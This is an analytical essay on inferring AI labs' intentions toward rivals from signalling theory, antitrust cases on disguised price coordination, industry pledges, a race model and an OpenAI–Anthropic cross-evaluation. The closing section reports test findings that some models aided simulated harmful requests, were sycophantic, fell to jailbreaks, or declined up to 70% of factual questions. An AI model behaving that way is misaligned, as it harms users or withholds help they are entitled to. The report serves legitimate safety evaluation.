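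With trust at *t* = 0.2, the first round separates benign labs from hostile ones if the amount at stake, *α*, is between 0.4 and about 0.67. Hostile labs also have a reason to share if less is at stake, and benign labs find sharing too risky if more is. With *t* = 0.1, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. So some first step always shows goodwill, however little the labs trust each other, but with less trust the step has to be smaller and the lab has to judge its size more exactly.

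Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd predicts. But benign players cooperated much less often than they should have, and they remained quite unsure of each other even after the most credible signals. Low initial trust also did more damage than the theory predicts. A lab that makes a well-judged sacrifice may therefore fail to convince its rival.

A sacrifice is stronger evidence when it is hard to fake. Rosenstock uses the term fakeability for how easily somebody can send a signal without the behaviour that should go with it. A slow gazelle can't leap high in front of a predator, so the leap shows that a gazelle is hard to catch. Poisonous frogs' bright colours are easier to fake, because harmless frogs can have them too. A lab that lets a rival read its unreleased training plans is sending a signal closer to the gazelle's. How much a lab gives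 up also depends on its circumstances. Lending a competitor computing chips is a real sacrifice for a lab that is short of them, but hardly one for a lab with plenty to spare.

This test wrongly points to rivals when they benefit by accident. A lab that publishes its best safety research helps its competitors, but it may be doing so to attract recruits. The test also misses cases in which a friendly lab can reassure rivals without giving anything up. *Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that a state can reassure others just by maintaining a cooperative public stance, if hiding hostile plans has serious drawbacks. Officials have to talk to each other to make such plans, so they must either talk freely and risk discovery or restrict who knows and plan badly. A lab whose staff often leak would have the same difficulty, so the absence of any leaked plan to exploit a rival's restraint is some evidence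 that no such plan exists.

### Response, persistence and timing

The fifth feature is that the act depends on the rival's response, and the lab adjusts afterwards. If a lab shares more after its competitor reciprocates and stops after a refusal, the competitor's behaviour evidently matters to it. An act whose benefit is praise from outsiders will usually go ahead either way. A stated condition is weaker evidence than an actual adjustment. For example, a lab can please the public by saying "We will pause if every other developer in the world does", which sounds like an offer to rivals, while knowing that nobody will ever hold it to its word.

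The test can also miss an opening gesture. In January 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, offered Zhou the American assessment of the Soviet threat "unilaterally and without any reciprocity". The offer had no conditions because it was carefully designed for Zhou. Burr observes that making it this way spared him from having to answer on the spot or admit that China needed the information.

Persistence, the sixth feature, means that the lab carries on after outsiders have stopped watching or have begun to punish it. Since outsiders no longer reward the act, something else must be keeping it going. Persistence requires costs that continue. Writers on international relations usually distinguish sinking costs, which a sender incurs at once and can't recover, from tying hands, where the sender incurs costs later if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment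 costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, which continue whatever the other side does. In Quek's experiments, installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high.

A lab may also continue cooperating out of habit, because it has signed a contract, or because it expects officials to take an interest again next year. Cooperation can also end while one side is still willing to continue. The briefings to China ended in 1975 because the Chinese declined the next one, though Kissinger was still offering them. Someone who saw only that the briefings had ended could easily have blamed Kissinger.

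The last feature is timing. If a lab's cooperative acts follow what its rivals do, rather than hearings, elections or funding rounds, rivals are probably the audience. A series of acts is better evidence than a single act, which shows very little because most weeks have some hearing or funding round that could explain it. This test is the easiest to misread. Outsiders also watch rivals, as they did when Altman's pledge followed Anthropic's, so an act that follows a rival's may be meant for outsiders. Timing can also obscure an act meant for a rival. Nixon went to Beijing in an election year and surely had voters in mind, but he was addressing Zhou in their private talks.

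### A press release and a private offer

Two hypothetical acts show how the tests work together. In the first, two labs issue a joint press release saying they share a commitment to safety and will exchange findings where appropriate. In the second, a lab's head of safety writes to her counterpart at a rival and offers to let three of his engineers spend a month with her lab's security logs and training plans, if three of hers can do the same at his.

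| Feature | Joint press release | Private offer of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Everyone can read it | One person at the rival gets it |
| Content | Nothing a competitor can use | Terms for the visit and the records |
| Verification | Nothing specific to check | The rival's own engineers read the logs |
| Sacrifice | None | The rival could copy the training plans |
| Response | Unchanged whatever either lab does next | Lapses if refused, with longer visits if accepted |
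| Persistence | Nothing to continue | A second visit after investors complain |
| Timing | The day before a Senate hearing | A week after an accident at the rival |

The press release is for outsiders, and the offer is for the rival. Neither verdict is hard, but both are fragile.

If the press release also said, "Each of us will delay our next model by three months if the other does," the channel and timing would stay the same, but the rival would have something it could use. The rival could also check the promise against the release date, would gain if the other lab waited, and would know what it had to do in return. It would now be an audience along with the senators. Because this one sentence changes four of the seven answers, an observer shouldn't count the features as independent pieces of evidence.

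Now suppose the head of safety sends a copy of her letter to a newspaper before the rival has replied. Her lab would lose secrets worth 6 in an inspection, but she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rival will accept, so the expected loss is 0.6. If praise for the lab's openness is worth 2, the lab gains from sending the letter even if the rival never answers. A refusal would also make the rival look bad. The original letter was a sacrifice, but this one is mostly an offer to make one, and a hostile lab could send it too, equally confident that nobody will accept. Labs that know how observers judge them can write such letters on purpose.

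Private acts are among the best evidence, but outsiders rarely hear of them. The record of Kissinger's briefing stayed secret for about thirty years. The private offers between labs that do become known are likely to be those that somebody wanted known or that came out in a lawsuit. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) studies governments that deliberately draw attention to one policy while they carry out another in secret. An empty press release therefore doesn't show that the two labs have no other dealings.

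### Addressed to a rival without being friendly

If we change one more detail of the private offer, so that the visiting engineers compare the prices each lab plans to charge large customers instead of reading security logs, the offer is still private, useful to the rival, open to checking and conditional. It exposes the sender to a competitor who might undercut it, and it would continue under threat of punishment. All the tests still indicate that the offer is addressed to the rival. But the two labs are colluding for profit, and each may be as anxious as ever to win the race.

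Rivals can also share a secret because both fear what a third party would do. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson argues in his book on covert intervention that even enemies treat each other's secret operations as open secrets that neither acknowledges, because they fear escalation, for instance under pressure from hawkish publics. Two labs might likewise keep quiet about each other's accidents, because either would suffer if legislators heard of them.

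Joint action against a third party is harder to distinguish from goodwill, because the help is real. Burr describes shared antagonism toward the Soviet Union as a crucial part of the rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. Marshal Ye thought the briefing showed that Nixon wanted better relations with China. He may have been right, but the briefing doesn't show how Nixon would have felt about China without the Soviet Union.

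Under Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs, a lab can help a rival generously and still have high enmity toward it. Suppose there are three labs, and whoever wins does so safely. The first lab gets 1 if it wins. Its enmity is 0.8 toward the second lab and 1 toward the third, so it gets 0.2 if the second wins and nothing if the third does. If it helps the second lab, some chance of winning shifts to that lab from both the third lab and the first. Each percentage point the third lab loses raises the first lab's expected payoff by 0.002, and each point the first lab loses lowers it by 0.008. The first lab will therefore help whenever the third lab loses more than four times as much as it does.

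If the lab's enmity toward the second lab were only 0.2, the same two figures would be 0.8 and 0.2, and it would help even if it lost up to four times as much as the third lab did. So an observer can learn little about enmity from the fact that the lab helped, but can learn a lot from the terms. The observer has to estimate how much the lab lowered its own chance of winning by helping, and what it got in return from customers, from collusion or at a third lab's expense.

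A rival can also learn something from an act that is not addressed to it. In the late 1980s Gorbachev released dissidents and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate. These were domestic decisions, but Western governments trusted him more because of them. Similarly, a lab that quietly gave its own safety staff the power to stop a launch might reassure a competitor that heard about it. This would mostly reduce the competitor's distrust, and the competitor would learn little about how much either lab would mind losing.

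## How do competition law and economics detect public statements meant for rivals?

An observer who has learned to discount public cooperation can still mistake a message to rivals for ordinary communication with customers or investors. A company may announce a price rise three weeks ahead to warn its customers or to ask its competitors to raise their prices too, and the announcement reads the same either way.

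US law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, so companies that want such an agreement have good reason to negotiate it through statements that seem meant for someone else. Competition authorities therefore have to work out which statements are meant for rivals, and they have recorded what persuaded them in past cases. Most of these records come from settlements, where no court tested the evidence at trial.

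### Air fares that nobody could buy

In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the airlines owned together. ATP collected the fares of nearly every domestic airline and sent them to other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. Airlines could attach a first ticket date to announce when a new fare would go on sale, and a last ticket date to announce when a current fare would end.

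The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) describes how airlines used these dates, which look like notices to customers, to negotiate fares with each other. Suppose an airline wanted to raise a fare from $200 to $240. It filed the higher fare with a first ticket date two weeks away. If its competitors filed the same increase with the same date, all the fares went up together. If one held out, the airline postponed the date and tried again, sometimes for several weeks. A Continental employee wrote that airlines could delay an increase "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

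Nobody could buy the $240 ticket in the meantime, so the proposal cost the airline nothing. An airline that actually raised its fare would lose passengers until the others followed. The first ticket date therefore let airlines replace a costly signal with cheap talk. This worked because each airline wanted the higher fare if the others charged it too, and each could quickly see whether they did.

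Airlines could also link fares on different routes by giving them the same footnote code. In April 1989 American offered discounts on a few daily flights between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta offered the discounts on all its flights on that route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a second version that would start later and cover only two flights. Between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, American filed the same low fares with the same code and last ticket date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta then limited its own discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Many travellers between Dallas and Chicago paid up to $138 more for a round trip as a result.

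The Department of Justice concluded that American had meant the date for Delta. It had several reasons to think that ticket dates in general were for competitors:

- Customers couldn't rely on them. The dates were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases a fare was still on sale 15 days or more after its last ticket date, and in 13% the airline withdrew it early.
- Customers couldn't see everything. Airlines used software to sort the whole day's changes by date and code, while travel agents saw one route at a time and no codes at all.
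- Airlines had no consistent policy on how much notice to give. They allowed as much time as they needed to reach agreement with each other.

The error rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because airlines change fares constantly and even dates given in good faith would often turn out wrong. Linking two routes with a code that no customer could see is much harder to explain innocently.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The government identified more than fifty agreements. One of its experts studied one of them in 29 of the 400 markets it affected, and found that passengers had paid at least $11 million extra. Deseret News' *Airlines to settle price fixing charges* puts the damage from 1988 to 1992 at up to half a billion dollars, while the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994) puts it at up to $1.9 billion.

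United and USAir settled first, and the other six airlines and ATP agreed to similar terms in March 1994. The terms had to stop the airlines from talking to each other while still letting them talk to customers.

| What an airline might publish | Treatment in the 1994 settlement |
|---|---|
| A fare that goes on sale at a future date | Forbidden |
| The date on which a sale ends | Allowed if the airline advertises it to likely customers, or is matching another airline's sale |
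| A general statement that rising costs will push up fares | Allowed |
| A press release giving the amount, route and date of a planned increase | Forbidden |
| A higher fare listed beside an identical cheaper one | Forbidden, since no sensible customer would buy it |
| A fare for travel in a later season, on sale now | Allowed |

Under the settlement, an airline could still raise a fare and hope the others would follow, but it had to put the new fare on sale and risk losing passengers. Ten years later the government accused American Airlines of violating the terms. The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. American Airlines* (2004) lists a contempt petition dated 6 August 2004, four days before the judgment was due to expire, and a settlement that September.

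### Offers made on calls with investors

Investors have more reason than airline passengers to hear about a company's plans, so it is easier to hide an offer to a competitor among things they want to know. Valassis printed the coupon booklets inserted in American newspapers, and had one competitor, News America. Competition between the two drove prices down by nearly 20% from 2001 to 2004. On 22 July 2004, Valassis held its quarterly call with securities analysts. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, Valassis executives used the call to propose terms to News America.

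On an earnings call, Valassis said it would stop competing for News America's customers if News America stopped competing for Valassis's. The price would return to $6.00 a page per thousand booklets, the level before the price war. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, the chief executive warned, "then we will go back to our previous strategy." Valassis also described how it would check whether News America was complying. The law firm Cahill, which quotes the warning, notes that competitors often monitor such calls.

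Investors would want to know that a price war might end, so the subject of the remarks alone couldn't show that they were meant for a competitor. The FTC also found that Valassis had not given analysts this kind of information before, and that analysts neither needed nor reported it. The lack of reporting is useful evidence because it shows how the supposed audience treated the message. It isn't conclusive, since analysts also ignore things that companies want them to notice. But a detailed offer that analysts ignore and only one competitor can accept is probably meant for the competitor. The FTC settled with Valassis in 2006 (*Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*).

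The evidence in the 2010 U-Haul case also included private communications. U-Haul and Avis Budget controlled more than 70% of the American market for one-way, self-drive truck rentals, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of U-Haul International, Inc*. In 2006 U-Haul's chief executive, Edward Shoen, learned that Budget was undercutting U-Haul. The Los Angeles Times' *U-Haul settles U.S. claims it tried to fix prices* (2010) quotes his memo telling staff to "[e]ither get below them or go up to a fair rate" and, whichever they chose, to let Budget know. Auto Rental News reports that he also had local dealers tell their counterparts at Budget and Penske, another rival, that U-Haul had raised its rates and that they should match them.

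Budget didn't match U-Haul's higher rates, and on a 2008 call with analysts, Shoen suggested that U-Haul would keep them as long as Budget didn't take market share by cutting its own. Budget could even stay 3 to 5% cheaper. Shareholders have some interest in U-Haul's prices, but the exact discount U-Haul would tolerate was far more useful to Budget. The earlier memo makes the call much easier to interpret because it shows that Shoen had already been trying to reach Budget by other means.

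The FTC's published analysis (2010) defined an invitation to collude as an improper communication showing that a company is "ready and willing to coordinate on price or output". The FTC didn't claim that Budget accepted U-Haul's invitation. If a competitor does accept, the FTC refers the matter to the Department of Justice for a criminal investigation. *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz, Commissioner Kovacic, and Commissioner Rosch* (2010) emphasised that U-Haul had settled a case about an invitation, and that the FTC had brought the case under a law against unfair methods of competition, which doesn't require a conspiracy. So a statement can be addressed to a rival even if the rival ignores it.

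### Shipping prices that carriers could change

European officials faced a problem in container shipping similar to the one with airlines. Shipping lines regularly announced "general rate increases" on their websites and in the trade press, usually three to five weeks ahead. Each announcement gave the amount of the increase, the route and the date, such as $500 more per container from Asia to northern Europe from 1 March, but not the price a customer would pay. The announcements weren't binding, so a line could postpone or reduce its increase after seeing what the others announced.

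The European Commission was concerned that customers learned very little from these announcements, while the lines could use them to test each other's intentions. In July 2016 it accepted commitments from 14 lines, including Maersk and MSC, without finding that they had broken the law. For three years from December 2016, the lines would no longer announce an increase as just an amount or percentage. They would announce prices no more than 31 days before they took effect and include the main charges, so that customers could understand them. During the period when a price applied, a line could charge less than it had announced but not more.

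Because the announced price was now a maximum, it was riskier to use as a proposal to rivals. Suppose a line wanted to find out whether its competitors would accept $2,500 a container. Under the old practice, it could announce an increase, see that nobody followed and drop it. Under the commitments, if it announced $2,500 and the others announced $2,900, it couldn't raise its price to match until the announced period ended. A line could still post a high price and discount it later, so the commitments didn't fully remove the problem, but they did give customers a figure they could use for planning.

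### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

Valassis and U-Haul stated their terms, but competitors may need to say much less if they already know roughly what each other wants. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2022) tested whether a vague phrase on investor calls was enough. It examined legacy carriers, the older American airlines with large national networks, whose executives often praised "capacity discipline", meaning roughly that airlines should limit the number of seats they offer.

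They collected transcripts of quarterly calls by 11 airlines from late 2002 to 2016 and used text analysis to find the calls in which executives discussed capacity discipline. They then matched these calls with records of how many seats each airline offered between pairs of airports. They classified a route as having communication only if at least two legacy carriers served it and all of those carriers had discussed capacity discipline.

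This rule made it possible to compare the same airline's behavior on different routes. Suppose Delta and American both discuss capacity discipline one quarter and United doesn't. A route that only Delta and American serve then counts as having communication, while a route that all three serve does not. Delta's statements to investors are the same in both cases, so if it cuts seats only on the first route, a general plan to shrink can't be the reason.

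Aryal and colleagues found that airlines offered 2.02% fewer seats when all the legacy carriers on a route discussed capacity discipline. On a route with 10,000 seats a month, that is about 200 seats, or one or two planeloads. The effect on any one route is small, but these airlines served many routes.

Aryal and colleagues found that seats fell only when the legacy carriers on a route had all been discussing capacity discipline at the same time. The most obvious innocent explanation is that airlines were truthfully telling investors about their own plans and then carrying them out. If so, an airline that discussed capacity discipline should have cut seats even when its competitors had not discussed it, and also on routes where it had no competitor, but the study found neither pattern.

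Falling demand might also have led executives both to talk about discipline and to cut flights. Aryal and colleagues therefore controlled for changes that affected a whole airline in a given quarter, and for trends at the airports at either end of a route. These controls make a general downturn an unlikely explanation. They can't rule out every change in demand that happened to hit exactly those routes where all the carriers had talked about discipline, because nobody assigned the phrase to airlines at random.

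Two further results are reasons for caution. When the authors defined markets by city instead of by airport, the effect appeared only if they left out New York and Washington, which each have several airports. They also found no effect that persisted after July 2015, when news broke that the Department of Justice was investigating whether airlines had colluded to limit seats. Airlines may have stopped coordinating once they knew that officials were listening, which would support the main finding. But the data covered only about a year and a half after the news, and the industry was also changing in other ways.

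The study also casts doubt on an assumption behind the 1994 settlement, in which the Department of Justice let airlines make general statements about future fares because it thought them too vague for coordination. "Capacity discipline" is just as vague, and investors have a legitimate interest in it. Someone reading a single transcript would have no good reason to think the phrase was meant for other airlines. The evidence comes from what the airlines did afterwards on thousands of routes.

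### Asking the government and agreeing with each other

In the United States, the legality of a joint statement can depend on whom the companies are addressing. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads that had run a publicity campaign for laws against trucking. The Supreme Court held that competition law doesn't forbid companies from trying together to persuade the government, even if they hope to damage their competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same rule to requests to executive officials. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. The airline settlement includes it, so the airlines could still discuss with each other which laws to ask Congress for, but not next month's fares.

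The protection covers a genuine request and whatever the government does in response, but not an agreement among the companies to do the same thing themselves. Two labs may jointly ask Congress to limit the size of training runs, but if they agree to observe that limit until Congress acts, competition law applies to the agreement. Competition law also applies to sham requests, such as a baseless lawsuit that companies file only to burden a competitor.

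In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted with little or no change. When the association considered approving plastic conduit, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they had been trying to influence the governments that used the code. The Supreme Court held that the Noerr doctrine didn't protect them, because the association was private and some of its voting members had a financial interest in the result.

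*The “Safety” Cartel*, a 2026 newsletter article, points out that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Labs that set such a threshold through their own association can't be sure of protection from competition law just because they expect governments to adopt it later. Courts usually judge this kind of cooperation by whether it serves a legitimate purpose and how it affects competition, and they don't have to decide whether the labs sincerely care about safety.

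In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which acknowledged that such collaboration can benefit consumers and described some kinds that the agencies would normally leave alone. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. This didn't change the law, but it left companies less certain how the agencies would apply it. The agencies took public comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had not issued one by mid-2026. One submission suggested leaving research collaborations alone if the participants' combined market share is below 25%. If officials defined the market as the most capable AI models, the largest labs together would probably exceed that.

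Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation can deter useful cooperation even when the fear has little basis. He lists forms of cooperation such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing computing power and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. One of the legal concerns he lists is restriction of output. A joint pause is the form of cooperation most likely to raise that concern, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less for a time. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

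Legal risk also changes what an observer can infer from the absence of a direct agreement. Suppose that without this risk, 60% of low-enmity labs and 10% of high-enmity labs would offer a rival a mutual pause. An observer who starts from a 0.30 chance of low enmity and sees no offer should lower the estimate to 0.16. Now suppose that lawyers dissuade nine in ten of the willing labs, so that only 6% of low-enmity labs and 1% of high-enmity labs make an offer. Seeing no offer should then lower the estimate only to 0.29. Labs that ask the US government for rules but propose nothing to each other may just be following legal advice.

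A lab's request for strict rules can be protected even if the lab wants to hurt a competitor, as the railroads wanted to hurt truckers.

### What carries over to AI labs

An observer without special access can ask some of the authorities' questions about a lab's statements. Suppose a chief executive tells investors that her lab will hold back its next model until June if its main competitor does too, and won't object if the competitor releases a smaller one in April. The April exception resembles Shoen's tolerance of a 3 to 5% discount. Investors may care about the June date, but the exception is mostly useful to the competitor. A general remark that the industry should be more careful reveals much less about its intended audience, although the airline study suggests that competitors can sometimes coordinate with equally vague words.

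The record of ticket dates suggests another check. If a lab keeps moving an announced release date, an observer can compare the changes with its competitors' announcements. If the date moves whenever a competitor's does, and customers have learned to ignore it, it is probably not meant for customers. But labs also delay models because a test fails or chips arrive late, and a few such changes could easily coincide with a competitor's by chance.

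It is harder to check whether labs restrain themselves after talking about restraint. Airlines file data on the seats they offer, and customers can see fares. Outsiders mostly can't see how much research a lab is doing, how much computing power a training run uses, or what the lab would have done without the statement. Release dates are public, but a lab can postpone a release and go on training the model. Even a real slowdown would be hard to detect if it were as small as the 2% effect in the airline study, which would be about a week for a model that takes a year to develop.

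Labs also offer far fewer comparisons than airlines. Aryal and colleagues could follow the same airline in the same quarter on many routes, some where its competitors had discussed capacity discipline and some where they hadn't. The handful of AI labs compete with largely the same rivals everywhere. If three of them call for caution in September and then release fewer models over the winter, an observer can't compare this with markets where one of them kept quiet. The calls may have coordinated a slowdown, or all three labs may have run into the same technical problem.

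The FTC could also argue that Valassis had no legitimate reason to propose its terms on the call, because the terms would only have raised prices for customers. That argument rarely works for restraint in AI development. Officials and the public may want labs to slow down as much as the labs want each other to, so a lab can have an honest reason to tell all of them the same thing.

Internal documents would help most, as they did with U-Haul and the airlines. Officials can demand them, while journalists and researchers have to wait for a lawsuit or a leak. A memo telling staff to make sure a competitor heard about a planned pause would show who the message was meant for, even if nobody could measure whether the lab had paused.

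## What do the labs' joint pledges and shared testing reveal about relations between them?

Without a memo like U-Haul's, an observer has to judge the AI labs' cooperation by what is visible from outside. Their joint acts range from pledges signed in front of cameras to a decision by Anthropic that hardly anyone outside the company could see at the time.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models for dangers before release, to protect the files that make up a trained model from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common standards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish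 the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model they couldn't keep below it.

The labs made both sets of promises at events hosted by governments, where a leading lab that stayed away would have stood out. The promises gave competitors little they could use or check. A promise to test a model doesn't show when the lab will release it. Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own risk threshold, so a lab that wanted to race could set a high one.

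The companies that signed went on to behave very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, failed xAI and Mistral, both of which had signed in Seoul, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index covers safety practice as a whole, so a failing grade doesn't prove that a company broke its Seoul promise. But the differences in grades suggest that careful and careless companies found the pledge equally easy to sign.

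The Frontier Model Forum also gave its members a place to talk privately. Outsiders can see who belongs to it but not what the members tell each other, so they learn about as much from membership alone as from a signature on a joint pledge. A company might join to learn from its competitors, to influence the standards, or to avoid looking bad by staying out.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what the company intends), have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to assess it, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for fixing any problems.

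The signatories' words suggest they were mainly addressing outsiders. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their statement that a company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in what each lab was building.

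A lab that needs the government's permission to launch a model, or wants its contracts, also has good reason to please officials, whatever it thinks of its rivals. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Altman told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" for a while. The same month, a directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports. Labs may have cared less about preventing a federal law, because Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

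A rival can check very little of this. The accord includes no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
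- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

The deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can see whether a company has announced an auditor on time. But the controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", a term that nobody had fully defined, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by Semafor. A lab could therefore meet every deadline with controls that cover very little.

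The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is the part of the accord most useful to rivals. At the meetings, each company can learn how the others test their models. A hostile lab would also want to attend, if only to stop the others from setting a standard that favors themselves. Makers of steel conduit did something similar when they packed a meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

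Several executives who attended the White House event didn't sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A refusal can be informative when refusals are rare, but Washington may never have asked these executives to sign. Nvidia and Anthropic both signed, although Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to the other companies and can profit whoever wins. The signatures alone don't show this difference in their interests.

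### A model of the accord

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. In his model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable during a dangerous period. The period begins when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. If there is no catastrophe, all three keep their businesses and one also wins a prize. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win it, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

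The result depends on how much danger a lab will accept to finish a month sooner. Suppose first that a common rule sets one speed for all three labs. Finishing earlier then doesn't improve any lab's chance of winning the prize. It only brings the same rewards sooner, which Gan values at 0.25% a month. The labs would therefore accept another month's delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.25%.

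A lab that chooses its own speed gains the same 0.25% and another 2.5% from its better chance at the prize, or 2.75% in total. But it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, because it ignores what the other two labs stand to lose. It will accept a month's delay only if this removes three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity *κ* and a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, the threshold is

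*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

compared with *r* under the common rule. The accord changes none of these quantities.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace by itself | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
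| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The dangerous period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. The second row is Gan's estimate of what audits might achieve if they got every lab to spend much more on safety. The risk falls, but the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If they spent the same amount on safety and also followed the common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't hold either, because each lab could gain by breaking it.

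Gan's payoffs also show why a signature is such weak evidence about enmity. He assumes that the prize is worth three times as much as the business each lab keeps. A winner therefore gets 4 and a loser 1, so a rival's safe win is worth a quarter as much to a lab as its own, and *e*, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, is 0.75. If the prize were worth only as much as the business, *e* would be 0.5, and the labs would use about 8% of their computing power for capability research. If it were worth nine times as much, *e* would be 0.9, and they would use 95%, the most they can. All of these labs could sign the accord and carry on at their preferred speed. Willingness to accept a binding limit of 8% would be much better evidence, because labs with an *e* of 0.9 would have to cut their capability research far more than labs with an *e* of 0.5.

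These figures are for one scenario and depend heavily on its assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgment. He also assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then set the contest sensitivity to produce that result, so we can't learn from the model whether real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, racing labs require a reduction of only 1.7% to accept a month's delay, which is still about seven times what the common rule requires. If that chance is below about 12%, or the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity makes labs race at the assumed speed.

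Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, below that limit. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than most because it assumes a full-speed takeoff (his name for the dangerous period) is under way.

Gan's conclusion about the accord depends on fewer assumptions than his figures do. As long as labs choose their own speed, and signing doesn't change the prize or how much of the danger each lab takes into account, they have the same reasons to hurry. Audits could still slow them indirectly, because an auditor who found a serious flaw might persuade the board to delay a model. Gan's analysis doesn't cover how audits work.

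The labs kept launching products after they signed. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface the same day, and Google announced a workplace agent on 8 October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. These launches fit Gan's prediction but are weak evidence for it, because the companies must have prepared them before September.

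Gan finds that one kind of cooperation, in which every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, would slow the labs as much as a common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all of them and add to a danger they all share. Publishing late or withholding some research would bring back part of the race. The labs' pledges concern safety, and none requires a lab to give up its lead in this way.

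### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company tested the other's public models through the interface (API) available to software developers. Each also relaxed some of its external safety filters, which would otherwise have interfered with the tests. Anthropic couldn't run tests that require reading a model's private reasoning.

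Anthropic ran thousands of simulated conversations in which one AI model tried to draw another into bad behaviour. It found that OpenAI's reasoning model, o3, generally did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with things like making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

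In the other half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Declining kept them from making things up but made them less useful.

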